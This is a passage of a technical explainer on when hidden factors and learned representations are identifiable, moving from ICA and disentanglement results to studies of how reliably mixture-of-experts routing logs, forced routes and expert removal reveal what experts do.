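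After retraining from a new seed, an auditor can't infer what an expert does from its number. If exactly one of 64 experts handles medical questions in the new model, a monitor left on expert 17 has a 1 in 64 chance of being on that expert. Matching algorithms can improve these odds, but they return a pairing even when no good one exists, just as relabelling does for draws that group the data differently. If the new model divides the work of the old expert 17 between two experts, a one-to-one matching will find at most one of them, and the monitor will miss the rest of the work. An auditor can look for this by checking whether the second-best match is nearly as good as the best, and by testing the matched expert on medical questions before relying on it.

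Some claims can be tested on a new checkpoint without matching its experts to the old ones. For example, "Removing the expert that receives the most medical text stops the model from giving medical advice" identifies the expert by a measurement that an auditor can repeat on any checkpoint. The auditor can therefore test the same claim on the new model, although it may be false there.

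## When hidden factors can be recovered from data

A latent factor is a hidden quantity that helps produce the data without appearing in it, such as the formality of a text or the angle of the light in a photograph. An analyst who says that a direction inside a network represents formality is claiming to have recovered a latent factor. But for some kinds of data, blends of the factors fit exactly as well as the original factors. This ambiguity can be far greater than in a mixture, where renumbering the components leaves each one intact.

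### Two Gaussian factors turned by 45 degrees

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent factors, each following a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose they produce two measurements:

$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - s_1.$$

Now turn the factors by 45 degrees:

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$. It depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are also independent normal variables with variance 1. Since $x_1 = \sqrt2\,z_1$ and $x_2 = \sqrt2\,z_2$, each measurement depends on only one of the rotated factors, although it depends on both $s_1$ and $s_2$. Under both descriptions, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal variables with variance 2, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The same is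 true for a rotation by any other angle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in multivariate statistics.

They also describe the classic solution, which is to use non-Gaussian factors. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The points $(s_1, s_2)$ then fill a square, and the turned points fill a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where $z_1 = \sqrt2$, $z_2$ must be 0, but where $z_1 = 0$, $z_2$ can be anything from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$. The turned factors are therefore uncorrelated but not independent, so an analyst who requires independence can reject them.

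Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation of the data whose outputs are independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the true factors, except for their order, scale and sign, if at most one of them is Gaussian. An engineer can use ICA to separate two voices recorded on two microphones, but can't tell from the result which voice was louder at the source.

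### Nonlinear mixing

Comon's theorem assumes that the factors combine linearly. If they can combine in any smooth, invertible way, independence no longer narrows down the possible factors much. For example, in data on the heights and weights of a large group of adults, the first component could be a person's height, and the second the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so the second component is independent of the first, and together they determine the weight. But weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight are a different pair of independent components that describes the same data equally well.

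In symbols, the second component is $g(x_1,x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$, and a function like it exists for any two continuous variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable can therefore pass for an independent component. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the recipe produces independent components even when the true factors were dependent. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved more generally that without limits on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions. They published the result in full in 1999.

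Non-Gaussian factors don't help here, because matching percentiles converts any continuous factor into a Gaussian one. Suppose one factor is at its 90th percentile and another is at its 50th. On the standard normal curve, these correspond to 1.28 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and $-0.91$, which are the 82nd and 18th percentiles. If the first factor falls to its 50th percentile, both new factors move to their 50th. The new factors are independent of each other and have the same distribution as the old ones, yet each depends on both originals. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that alternatives in which each new factor depends on all the originals exist for any set of two or more independent factors that have a density.

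### What happened when researchers tried anyway

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues was aimed at research on disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor. Many groups were trying to do this unsupervised, from images without labels. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders turn each image into a short list of noisy numbers, and each new method added its own penalty to make the coordinates more independent. An impossibility theorem about arbitrary data does not show that these methods must fail on real images, which might have structure that the methods happen to exploit.

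The team trained more than 12,000 models, running six methods at six penalty strengths on seven image data sets, with 50 seeds for each combination and the same network architecture throughout. They knew the true factors behind every image, so they could score each model on six published measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The team also could not find a way to recognise the good runs without labels. They took the settings that had scored best in one case and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The chosen settings did at least as well 81% of the time when only the seed changed, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance,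 when the data set and the measure both changed.

This experiment tested retraining, so it doesn't prove that each image set had many equally good solutions. Some of the variation between seeds may come from training runs that got stuck. But the scores varied widely even though the penalties largely worked as intended, with the noisy coordinates becoming less correlated as the penalty grew. The study's methods are now dated, and its images were simple and its networks small by current standards. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree about which representations are disentangled, so which run counts as good can depend on the measure.

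Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state what assumptions or supervision their future work relies on. Much of the theory published since then includes such statements.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

One way to recover hidden factors is to observe something extra about each data point, such as its class or recording time. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) calls this an auxiliary variable, $u$. The paper assumes that the factors are independent once $u$ is known, and that their distributions change with $u$.

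The two Gaussian factors show why this helps. Suppose both have variance 1 in the morning, but the variance of $s_2$ rises to 4 in the afternoon. The turned factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ are still independent in the morning, but in the afternoon their covariance is $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so an analyst who requires independence at both times can reject them. If only the means had changed, the turned factors would have been independent in the afternoon too. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change with $u$, a linear blend of the factors remains undetermined.

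Outside such exceptions, their theorem shows that the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, change of scale for each. If $k$ parameters describe the distribution of each of $n$ factors, there must be $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which the parameters differ in sufficiently unrelated ways. Two factors whose means and variances both vary would require five values. In simulations with five factors and 40 time segments, a VAE that used the segment labels recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two of the disentanglement methods failed on the same data. The team first claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, which would include text, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew that claim.

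Interventions on the factors can also make them recoverable. Suppose an analyst has recovered the factors up to a linear blend, and then collects data with $s_1$ held fixed while the other factors vary freely. Any blend that stays constant in the new data must give zero weight to all the other factors, so it can only be $s_1$, up to scale and a constant shift. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2023 for factors mixed by polynomial functions. Each factor needs its own intervention, and factors without one may remain blended. These interventions act on the process that generates the data, as when someone translates a text without changing its content. They differ from overwriting activations inside a network, but an auditor who writes prompts that hold one property fixed is intervening on the data in a similar way.

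A third approach limits which factors affect which measurements. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that sparse mixing can be enough without any auxiliary variable, provided that each factor is the only one shared by some group of measurements. Three measurements that depend on factors 1 and 2, factors 2 and 3, and factors 1 and 3, respectively, meet this condition. For example, only factor 1 affects both the first and the third. Height and weight don't meet it, and in both accounts of them, one measurement depends on one component and the other on two, so preferring fewer connections doesn't favor either account. This result requires sparse connections, whereas sparse autoencoders rely on sparse activity, which has separate uniqueness theorems.

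| What the analyst assumes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian factors, linear mixing | Any rotation of the factors |
| At most one Gaussian factor, linear mixing | Order, scale and sign |
| Independent factors, any smooth mixing | Nearly everything |
| An auxiliary variable that changes more than the means | Order, and a possibly nonlinear scale for each factor |
| An auxiliary variable that only shifts Gaussian means | A linear blend of the factors |
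| Polynomial mixing, each factor held fixed in turn | Order, scale and a constant shift |
| Sparse mixing with a distinctive pattern for each factor | Order, and a possibly nonlinear scale for each factor |

A nonlinear change of scale doesn't affect which coordinate tracks formality, but it can make a monitor with a fixed threshold unreliable, just as rescaling a ReLU unit can.

### When two language models share a representation

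Language models learn by prediction, and for them the evidence about the final representation is stronger. When such a model has read a context $x$, its last layer holds a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ coordinates. The model also has a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$, and it computes the probability that $y$ comes next as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

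Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked what two models of this kind must share if they give every token the same probability in every context. The proof is short. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

If a second model, made of $f'$ and $g'$, has the same probabilities, the right-hand side must have the same value for both models. Stacking the difference vectors for $M$ pairs of tokens as rows gives a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second, with $Lf(x) = L'f'(x)$ for every context $x$. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x) = L^{-1}L'f'(x)$, so one representation is a fixed linear transformation of the other.

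The invertibility requirement is called the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least $M+1$ tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 coordinates, so its vocabulary is large enough to meet this minimum. When the condition holds, if a linear probe can read something from one model, a suitably transformed version of that probe can read it from the other. This does not guarantee that individual coordinates match, because the transformation between the models can mix coordinates.

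Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have representations of different sizes. Suppose $f(x)$ has three coordinates but the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane. The part of $f(x)$ perpendicular to the plane never affects a prediction, so two models with identical outputs can store different things there. They prove that two models have the same next-token probabilities exactly when the parts of their representations that affect predictions differ only by an invertible linear transformation.

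Some linear properties therefore hold either in every model with a given output distribution or in none of them. For example, a linear probe on the representation of a text might reproduce the answer the model would give if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?" If the probe works in one model because of the parts of the representation that affect predictions, it works in all of them. Parallel directions may carry over only partially. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In another model with the same outputs, the two differences need only be parallel within the part of the representation that affects predictions. A probe that reads the rest of the representation could work perfectly on one model and fail on another with the same outputs.

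Marconato and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to trained models. Two networks would have the same distribution if both matched the distribution of real text exactly. But a model of this form gives every sequence some probability, and some sequences never occur in real text, so it can't match exactly, and separately trained models have similar distributions at best.

### Nearly equal is not enough

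Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this gap matters. An image classifier might have a two-dimensional representation in which the label vectors point in different directions around a circle and each image lies near the direction of its own label. A second classifier might have the labels in a different order around the circle, with the images moved to match. An invertible linear transformation of the plane can turn, stretch or reflect the circle of directions but cannot shuffle it, so for most reorderings no linear transformation maps one representation onto the other.

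Lengthening all the label vectors makes both classifiers more confident, and for each image they both put nearly all the probability on the same label. In the team's simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the similarity of their representations, on a scale where 1 means linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001.

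This pair was deliberately constructed, but the team saw a related pattern in ordinary training. They trained small classifiers several times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In one run's representations, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another's they lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the similarity of their representations was 0.55. Their output distributions were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The trained pair is therefore evidence that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but only the constructed pair supports the claim about nearly equal distributions.

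The usual divergence misses the reordering because it gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs. It hardly changes if a classifier shown a picture of a truck gives "horse" a chance of one in a billion instead of one in a million, but the ratio between those chances depends on where horses lie in the representation. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how the log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If it is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so with 1,600 coordinates the bound is only informative if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0003. They say the bound is looser than necessary. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations, which gives some reason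 to expect better agreement between large models than between the tiny ones in these tests.

If two checkpoints give the same answers, or even the same top-token probabilities, that is weak evidence that a linear probe trained on one will work on the other. Refitting the probe on the new checkpoint and testing it there is usually simpler than proving that the old probe still applies. These results all concern the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers, where much interpretability work takes place, as an open problem.

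### Modules as latent factors

A task may have hidden parts. Someone who can push green boxes and jump over red ones can probably jump over green ones too, because they learned the actions and the colours separately. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) ask when a network that sees only whole tasks will recover the parts.

They use a "teacher" network with known modules and train a "student" to imitate it. Each teacher module is a matrix of weights $\Theta_m$. A hidden task code $z$ sets how much of each module a task uses, and the combined matrix processes the input:

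$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\,\Theta_m, \qquad \text{output} = a\cdot\psi\big(W(z)\,x\big).$$

Here $M$ is the number of modules, $\psi$ is a nonlinear function and $a$ is a vector of output weights that all tasks share. The student has the same form but is not given $z$, so it has to infer its own code for each task from examples.

Suppose there are six modules and every task uses two. Training covers tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Even if the student fits all of these perfectly, it will probably fail on a task that combines modules 1 and 6. The weights of the two modules are added neuron by neuron, so both modules need their neurons in the same order. The student may have learned modules 1 to 3 in one order and modules 4 to 6 in another, because no training task combines modules from both groups. Adding tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 fixes this, and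 the student can then handle any combination.

The theorem generalises this example. It requires that:

- every module appears in some training task, a condition the team trace to Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues;
- chains of shared modules connect all the kinds of task, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation;
- the student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

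With unlimited data on each task and some technical conditions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also fit every other combination of modules. The number of tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules. When every task uses two modules, three randomly drawn tasks for each pair used in training are enough. A chain of 100 modules has 99 linked pairs, so 297 tasks suffice, even though there are 4,950 possible pairs.

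Even this student does not recover the teacher's individual modules, only an invertible linear transformation of them (up to the order and signs of the neurons). For example, a student whose first two modules are $\Theta_1+\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_1-\Theta_2$ can use them in amounts $(z_1+z_2)/2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/2$ to get exactly $z_1\Theta_1 + z_2\Theta_2$. This is the same kind of blending as with the two Gaussian factors. If $\Theta_1$ handles pushing and $\Theta_2$ handles jumping, removing either student module damages both skills, and an auditor who assigned one skill to each module would be wrong. Identifying the individual modules requires a further assumption, such as a preference for codes that use few modules at once.

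The experiments agree with the theorem fairly well. With randomly generated teachers, the student's modules matched the teacher's closely after a linear transformation when the tasks were connected, and noticeably less well when they were not. In a harder version with several layers and limited data, the team trained a linear decoder to predict the true task code from the student's inferred code, then tested it on module combinations absent from the student's training. The decoder explained nearly all the variance when the training tasks were connected and covered every module. Its accuracy fell sharply when the tasks were disconnected, even though they still covered every module. Students trained only on single-module tasks also did badly on combinations. These results come from three seeds per condition.

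The student's size did not have to meet the theorem's requirement exactly, and a slightly larger student trained better. But for tasks that switch modules fully on or off, recovery declined once the student had more than twice as many modules as the teacher or more than eight times as many hidden neurons. A student with spare modules can use a separate one for each training task and never learn the shared parts. Developers of large models can't check this condition because they don't know how many modules their data require. Schug and colleagues also note that their theorem describes perfect solutions and does not show that training will reach one.

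In the teacher-student setting, success on all new combinations is equivalent to recovering the modules up to a linear transformation. Outside that setting, such success is poor evidence that separate parts of a network do separate jobs. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks, with no modules built in, also learn to handle new combinations when the data and the network are large enough.

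*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning in language models. It treats a reasoning trace as the product of hidden choices among skills and ways of passing on intermediate results. It gives conditions under which the traces determine those choices, how they connect and their probabilities, up to a relabelling of each. The modules recovered this way are part of the process that generated the traces. Evidence from inside a trained model is needed to determine whether a particular expert implements one of those skills.

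## What a routing record shows about an expert's job

The easiest evidence to collect about a mixture-of-experts model is a routing log, which records the experts the router selected for each token at each layer and how much weight each one got. If the log lists expert 17 for the token "insulin", then expert 17 ran on that token and its weighted output went into the layer's sum. The log doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on what expert 17 did with "insulin", which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

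A routing log contains a great deal of information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from expert selections alone. After training on 100 million tokens, its top guess was right for 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. The router chooses experts from a token's activations, so its choices carry information about the token. Most things that can be predicted from the text, such as its topic or language, should therefore be predictable from the log too. This doesn't depend on what the experts do, since a router could produce an equally informative log if all its experts were identical.

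### Reading a label off the log

If expert 17 gets 30% of the routing weight on medical text and 30% on everything else, its medical share is no sign that it specializes in medicine. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a "standing committee" of two to five experts took 14% to 70% of the routing weight, whatever the domain. Analysts therefore often use lift, an expert's share of the routing weight on medical text divided by its share on all text. Expert 17 has a lift of 1, while an expert with 6% of the weight on medical text and 1% on all text has a lift of 6.

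Measures of this kind do reveal structure. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the 1% of neurons most specific to each domain in six models. One tenth of the experts contained 53% to 84% of these neurons, compared with about 10% if they had been spread evenly. Repeating the selection on a second sample of text identified the same experts and many of the same neurons within them.

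*RouterInterp* (2026) started from the experts instead. For each expert, it took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would select that expert, and grouped them by meaning. On average the 20 features fell into about 11 groups in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, only slightly fewer than a random assignment would give.

The two results are compatible because the few experts that receive most medical text can each also handle ten unrelated things. Labels also don't carry over well between models. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes that Mixtral's developers reported little specialisation by domain, while OLMoE's developers found clearer patterns. The paper recommends studying routing for specific inputs and layers.

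### How experts come to divide the work

At the start of training from scratch, experts differ only in their random weights. The router happens to favour some of them for certain tokens, and training improves only the experts that ran. The favoured experts get better at those tokens, so the router learns to send them more tokens. If nothing counteracts this, a few experts can end up processing most of the tokens.

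Developers usually add a load-balancing loss to prevent it. A common version, which Google researchers used in their Switch Transformer models, is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and an even split, $N\sum f_iP_i$ is $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 1$. If one expert takes everything, it is 4.

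Renumbering the experts leaves this formula unchanged. It rewards an even split of tokens regardless of which tokens go to which expert, so a model could satisfy it by routing at random. Even usage is therefore not evidence of specialisation. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) analyses a symmetric model in which no expert has an intrinsic advantage, so any imbalance comes from the routing dynamics alone. Such accidental patterns can last, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that routing "ossifies" early in training, and more so when the training data repeat.

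Load balancing also affects which properties of the text a log can reveal. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) proves that it discourages routing by anything the inputs have in common. The reason is fairly simple. Let the router's scores for an activation vector $x$ be $Px$, with one entry for each of $E$ experts. While the scores are small, expert $i$ gets a probability of about

$$\frac1E\Big(1 + (Px)_i - \overline{Px}\Big),$$

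where the bar denotes the average over experts. Averaging over many tokens replaces $x$ with its mean, $\mu$. The average probabilities are then equal only if every entry of $P\mu$ is the same. This is the common shift that leaves routing unchanged, so the shared part of the input has no influence on which expert runs. The lemma covers a router trained only to balance its load. In ordinary training, one should expect the router to play down shared directions rather than ignore them.

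The routing log of a model trained almost entirely on medical text may show no "medical expert", even though every expert processes medical content, because "medical" doesn't distinguish one token from another. The missing label is then no evidence that the model lacks medical skill.

A developer's choice of load-balancing method can also change how much the router's weights reveal about the experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the usual balancing loss with a rule that only adjusts a bias for each expert, in models with 64 routed experts per layer. The loss made the router's weight vectors collapse, so they no longer matched the experts they select.

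The division of work among experts is still not purely arbitrary. *PRISM* (2026) trained a vision model to combine what several "teacher" models know, repeating the training with different seeds. After the researchers matched the experts across runs, the same broad pattern reappeared, with different groups of experts serving different teachers. The pattern was sharp in early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one. Language models may well be less consistent, because ordinary text provides less clear dividing lines than several distinct teachers do. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found that quite different routing arrangements reached equivalent language-modelling quality.

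### Two models with the same log

A perfectly regular routing log is not enough to establish that the experts perform the computation. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a counterexample. Suppose each input contains a state $S$ and a request $I$ for one of $K$ operations $F_1,\dots,F_K$, such as doubling the state or adding 7 to it.

In both models, the router selects expert $I$. In the shared-path model, the part of the network that every input passes through computes $F_I(S)$, and every expert outputs zero. In the expert-path model, the shared part contributes nothing, and each expert $i$ computes $F_i(S)$. The two models give the same output and the same log for every input.

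An auditor can tell them apart by forcing the router's choice. Suppose the state is 3 and the request is to double it.

| | Shared-path model | Expert-path model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in the log | "Double" | "Double" |
| Normal output | 6 | 6 |
| Output with the "add 7" expert forced | 6 | 10 |

Forced-route fidelity is the probability that forcing expert $J$ produces $F_J(S)$. It is 1 in the expert-path model. The shared-path model always outputs $F_I(S)$, so its fidelity is $P(F_I(S)=F_J(S))$. If the operations never give the same result, this happens only when $J = I$. When the auditor picks $J$ uniformly and independently of the input,

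$$P(J=I) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(I=i)\,P(J=i) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(I=i) = \frac1K.$$

With eight operations, the fidelity is $1/8$, or 12.5%, although the experts do nothing. Every success comes from a trial in which the auditor happened to force the expert the router would have picked anyway. Without those trials, the fidelity is 0% in the shared-path model and 100% in the expert-path model.

The baseline is a little higher if different operations sometimes agree. Wang and colleagues' experiments used the four operations $s+1$, $s+7$, $2s$ and $3s+5$ on the numbers 0 to 30, with results taken modulo 31. Of the 16 ordered pairs of operations, four pair an operation with itself, and ten others agree at exactly one of the 31 states. The baseline is therefore $\tfrac{4}{16} + \tfrac{10}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{31} = \tfrac{67}{248}$, or about 0.27.

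The uniqueness theorems for gated mixtures don't exclude this example, because they require the experts to differ and cover layers in which the experts alone produce the output. Real models have shared paths, such as attention layers and the residual connections that carry activations past each layer. Many recent models also have a shared expert that runs on every token.

### Forcing routes in trained networks

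A counterexample shows only what is possible, so it matters how trained networks behave. Wang and colleagues trained small four-layer Transformers whose layers shared four experts. They taught the router to select a designated expert for each operation, which it did perfectly. In networks trained on the full data, forcing an expert at all four layers produced that expert's operation 95% of the time, so the labels were mostly accurate about what the routes did. In networks trained on only 64 example sequences, the router still selected the designated expert every time, but forcing an expert produced its operation only 37% of the time. Some of that shortfall may be due to lack of skill, since similar networks trained on 64 sequences were near chance at getting the final answer.

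The team then added a training objective that rewarded the right response to a forced route, which raised the fidelity to 1. But that figure again came from forcing all four layers at once, and forcing one layer at a time gave an average of only 0.33. The first layer reached 0.40 to 0.60 depending on the seed, while the other three stayed at about 0.27, the baseline for experts that do nothing. The evidence supports the claim that a given route through all four layers doubles the number, but not that a given expert in layer 3 does.

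Even the label "doubles" can overstate what a route has learned. In separately trained networks, fidelity was 1 for combinations of state and operation seen in training and 0.002 for combinations withheld from training. Those routes had learned something closer to a table of answers than a rule, and an auditor who tested only combinations seen in training would not have noticed.

Networks with the same accuracy can also depend on their experts to very different degrees. Wang and colleagues compared three networks that had separate experts in each layer with three that each reused one set across layers. All six solved the test problems almost perfectly. When the team replaced the selected expert with a random alternative at a single point, the error rate rose by 11 to 14 percentage points in the networks with separate experts and by 2 to 4 points in the networks that reused experts.

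Forcing routes doesn't guarantee that a short job description exists, either. An auditor has to summarise the input, perhaps by its topic. Suppose two inputs share a summary, but forcing both through the same expert gives outputs a distance $\delta$ apart. A description based only on the summary predicts the same output for both, so it is wrong by at least $\delta/2$ on one of them. For example, if expert 17 treats questions about children's doses differently from questions about adults', a description of what it does to "medical questions" can't be exact.

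### Whether heavily used experts matter more

Developers who want a smaller model often prune it by deleting the experts that seem least important. Many choose these experts from routing statistics, assuming that an expert's use predicts the effect of removing it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested this assumption in three open models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each has 60 or 64 routed experts per layer and runs four to eight of them on each token.

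The team examined four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average weight it gets when selected, the average size of its activations, and their spread. At each of 200 token positions in Wikipedia text, they used one of these statistics to rank the experts that had run. They set the output of the top-ranked expert to zero and measured the increase in the model's loss on the next token, then did the same for the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic tracks importance, removing the top-ranked expert should usually increase the loss more. Four statistics at five layers in three models make 60 tests, which the paper calls cells.

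None of the 60 met the team's standard, which required a $p$-value below 0.0025 on a $t$-test (the threshold is corrected for running 20 tests per model) and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to outliers. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is the average difference in damage divided by its standard deviation, stayed below 0.23 throughout.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by the weight the router had given them on that token. This ranking did predict damage in OLMoE's last layer ($d = 0.231$, $p = 0.0013$). They take this as evidence that their test could have detected a signal in the other statistics.

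That contrast is weaker than it looks. In Qwen's last layer, the spread of an expert's activations had almost the same effect size, 0.222, with $p = 0.002$ on the $t$-test. The team rejected this result because its Wilcoxon $p$-value was 0.036, but the control's Wilcoxon $p$-value was 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. Both results fail if the Wilcoxon $p$-value has to meet the corrected threshold, and both pass if it only has to be below 0.05.

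Two hundred positions per cell are also too few to support strong negative conclusions. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate. By a rough calculation that considers only the $t$-test, a true effect of 0.3 would have passed the 0.0025 threshold about 90% of the time, an effect of 0.2 about 40% of the time, and an effect of 0.1 about 5% of the time. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge the wide intervals and don't claim that the effects are exactly zero.

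Of the 60 estimated effects, 44 are positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation size, although the paper describes the signs as inconsistent, as one would expect from noise. This hints at a weak relationship, but it isn't a formal result because the tests may not be independent. A relationship this weak would be of little use to an auditor. If the differences in damage are normally distributed, an effect of 0.1 means that the higher-ranked expert matters more at only 54% of positions.

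In OLMoE and Qwen, experts with higher routing weights shifted the model's activations more at every layer the team examined. In Qwen, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. In OLMoE, however, the last layer was the only one where the size of this shift was strongly related to the effect on the output. An expert can change the activations substantially without changing the answer, for instance because later layers compensate.

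### Removing seven of eight experts

Redundancy explains much of this result. OLMoE runs eight experts on each token in each layer. Engmann and colleagues removed the highest-weighted experts one after another, working in one layer at a time. The average increases in loss across the six layers they tested were as follows.

| Experts removed | Layers 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9 | Layer 15 (the last) |
|---|---|---|
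| 1 of 8 | 0.009 to 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.013 to 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.020 to 0.083 | 0.431 |

The loss is in nats, so a rise of 0.083 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the earlier layers, then, removing nearly any set of experts looks harmless on average. Pruning can succeed there even if the statistic does not identify which experts matter.

The same redundancy makes the results of removing one expert at a time hard to interpret. As in the two-node network, if removing only expert 17 changes nothing, that is not evidence that it was idle.

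Removing experts can also do serious damage on particular tokens even when it does little harm on average. With seven experts removed, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested. But the worst 5% of positions in the last layer lost at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a fourteenth or less. In the earlier layers, the corresponding figure reached 0.7 nats, which halves that probability. An auditor concerned with rare requests needs to test them directly, because an average over Wikipedia text could hide a large effect on them. Removing seven experts in one layer is also weak evidence of what would happen if they were removed in every layer at once.

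### Looking for whole modules in Command A+

Perhaps jobs belong to groups of experts rather than to single experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this in Command A+, Cohere's open model with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has 128 routed experts, eight of which run on each token, and one shared expert.

The team ran labelled text through the model and, for each of six subjects, picked the family of 16 experts with the highest lift. They recorded the families and their supposed jobs before removing any, so they couldn't adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. To remove a family, they set its router scores to minus infinity in every layer, so the next-best experts replaced it. Engmann and colleagues had set an expert's output to zero without replacing it. Zeroing the output measures what an expert contributed to a token, whereas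 masking the router measures how well the model performs without the expert.

A family counted as a module if removing it met two conditions. The damage to its own subject had to exceed the mean damage from removing 16 random experts by more than two standard deviations, calculated over about ten random draws. The damage to every other subject of the same kind (another language, or another skill) had to be at most a third as large as the damage to its own. The team applied these conditions to the raw figures, then again in a stricter form that allowed for sampling error.

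| Family | Rise in loss on its own subject | Random-expert threshold | Largest rise on another subject | Module on raw figures? | Module on the stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, by 0.002 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
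| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, by 0.009 | No |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Only the Arabic family of experts passed both versions of the test. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. Removing each of the other families, except "general", also did more damage to that family's own subject than removing random experts did. Those experts therefore mattered, but the results didn't support the claim that they mattered mainly for their own subject.

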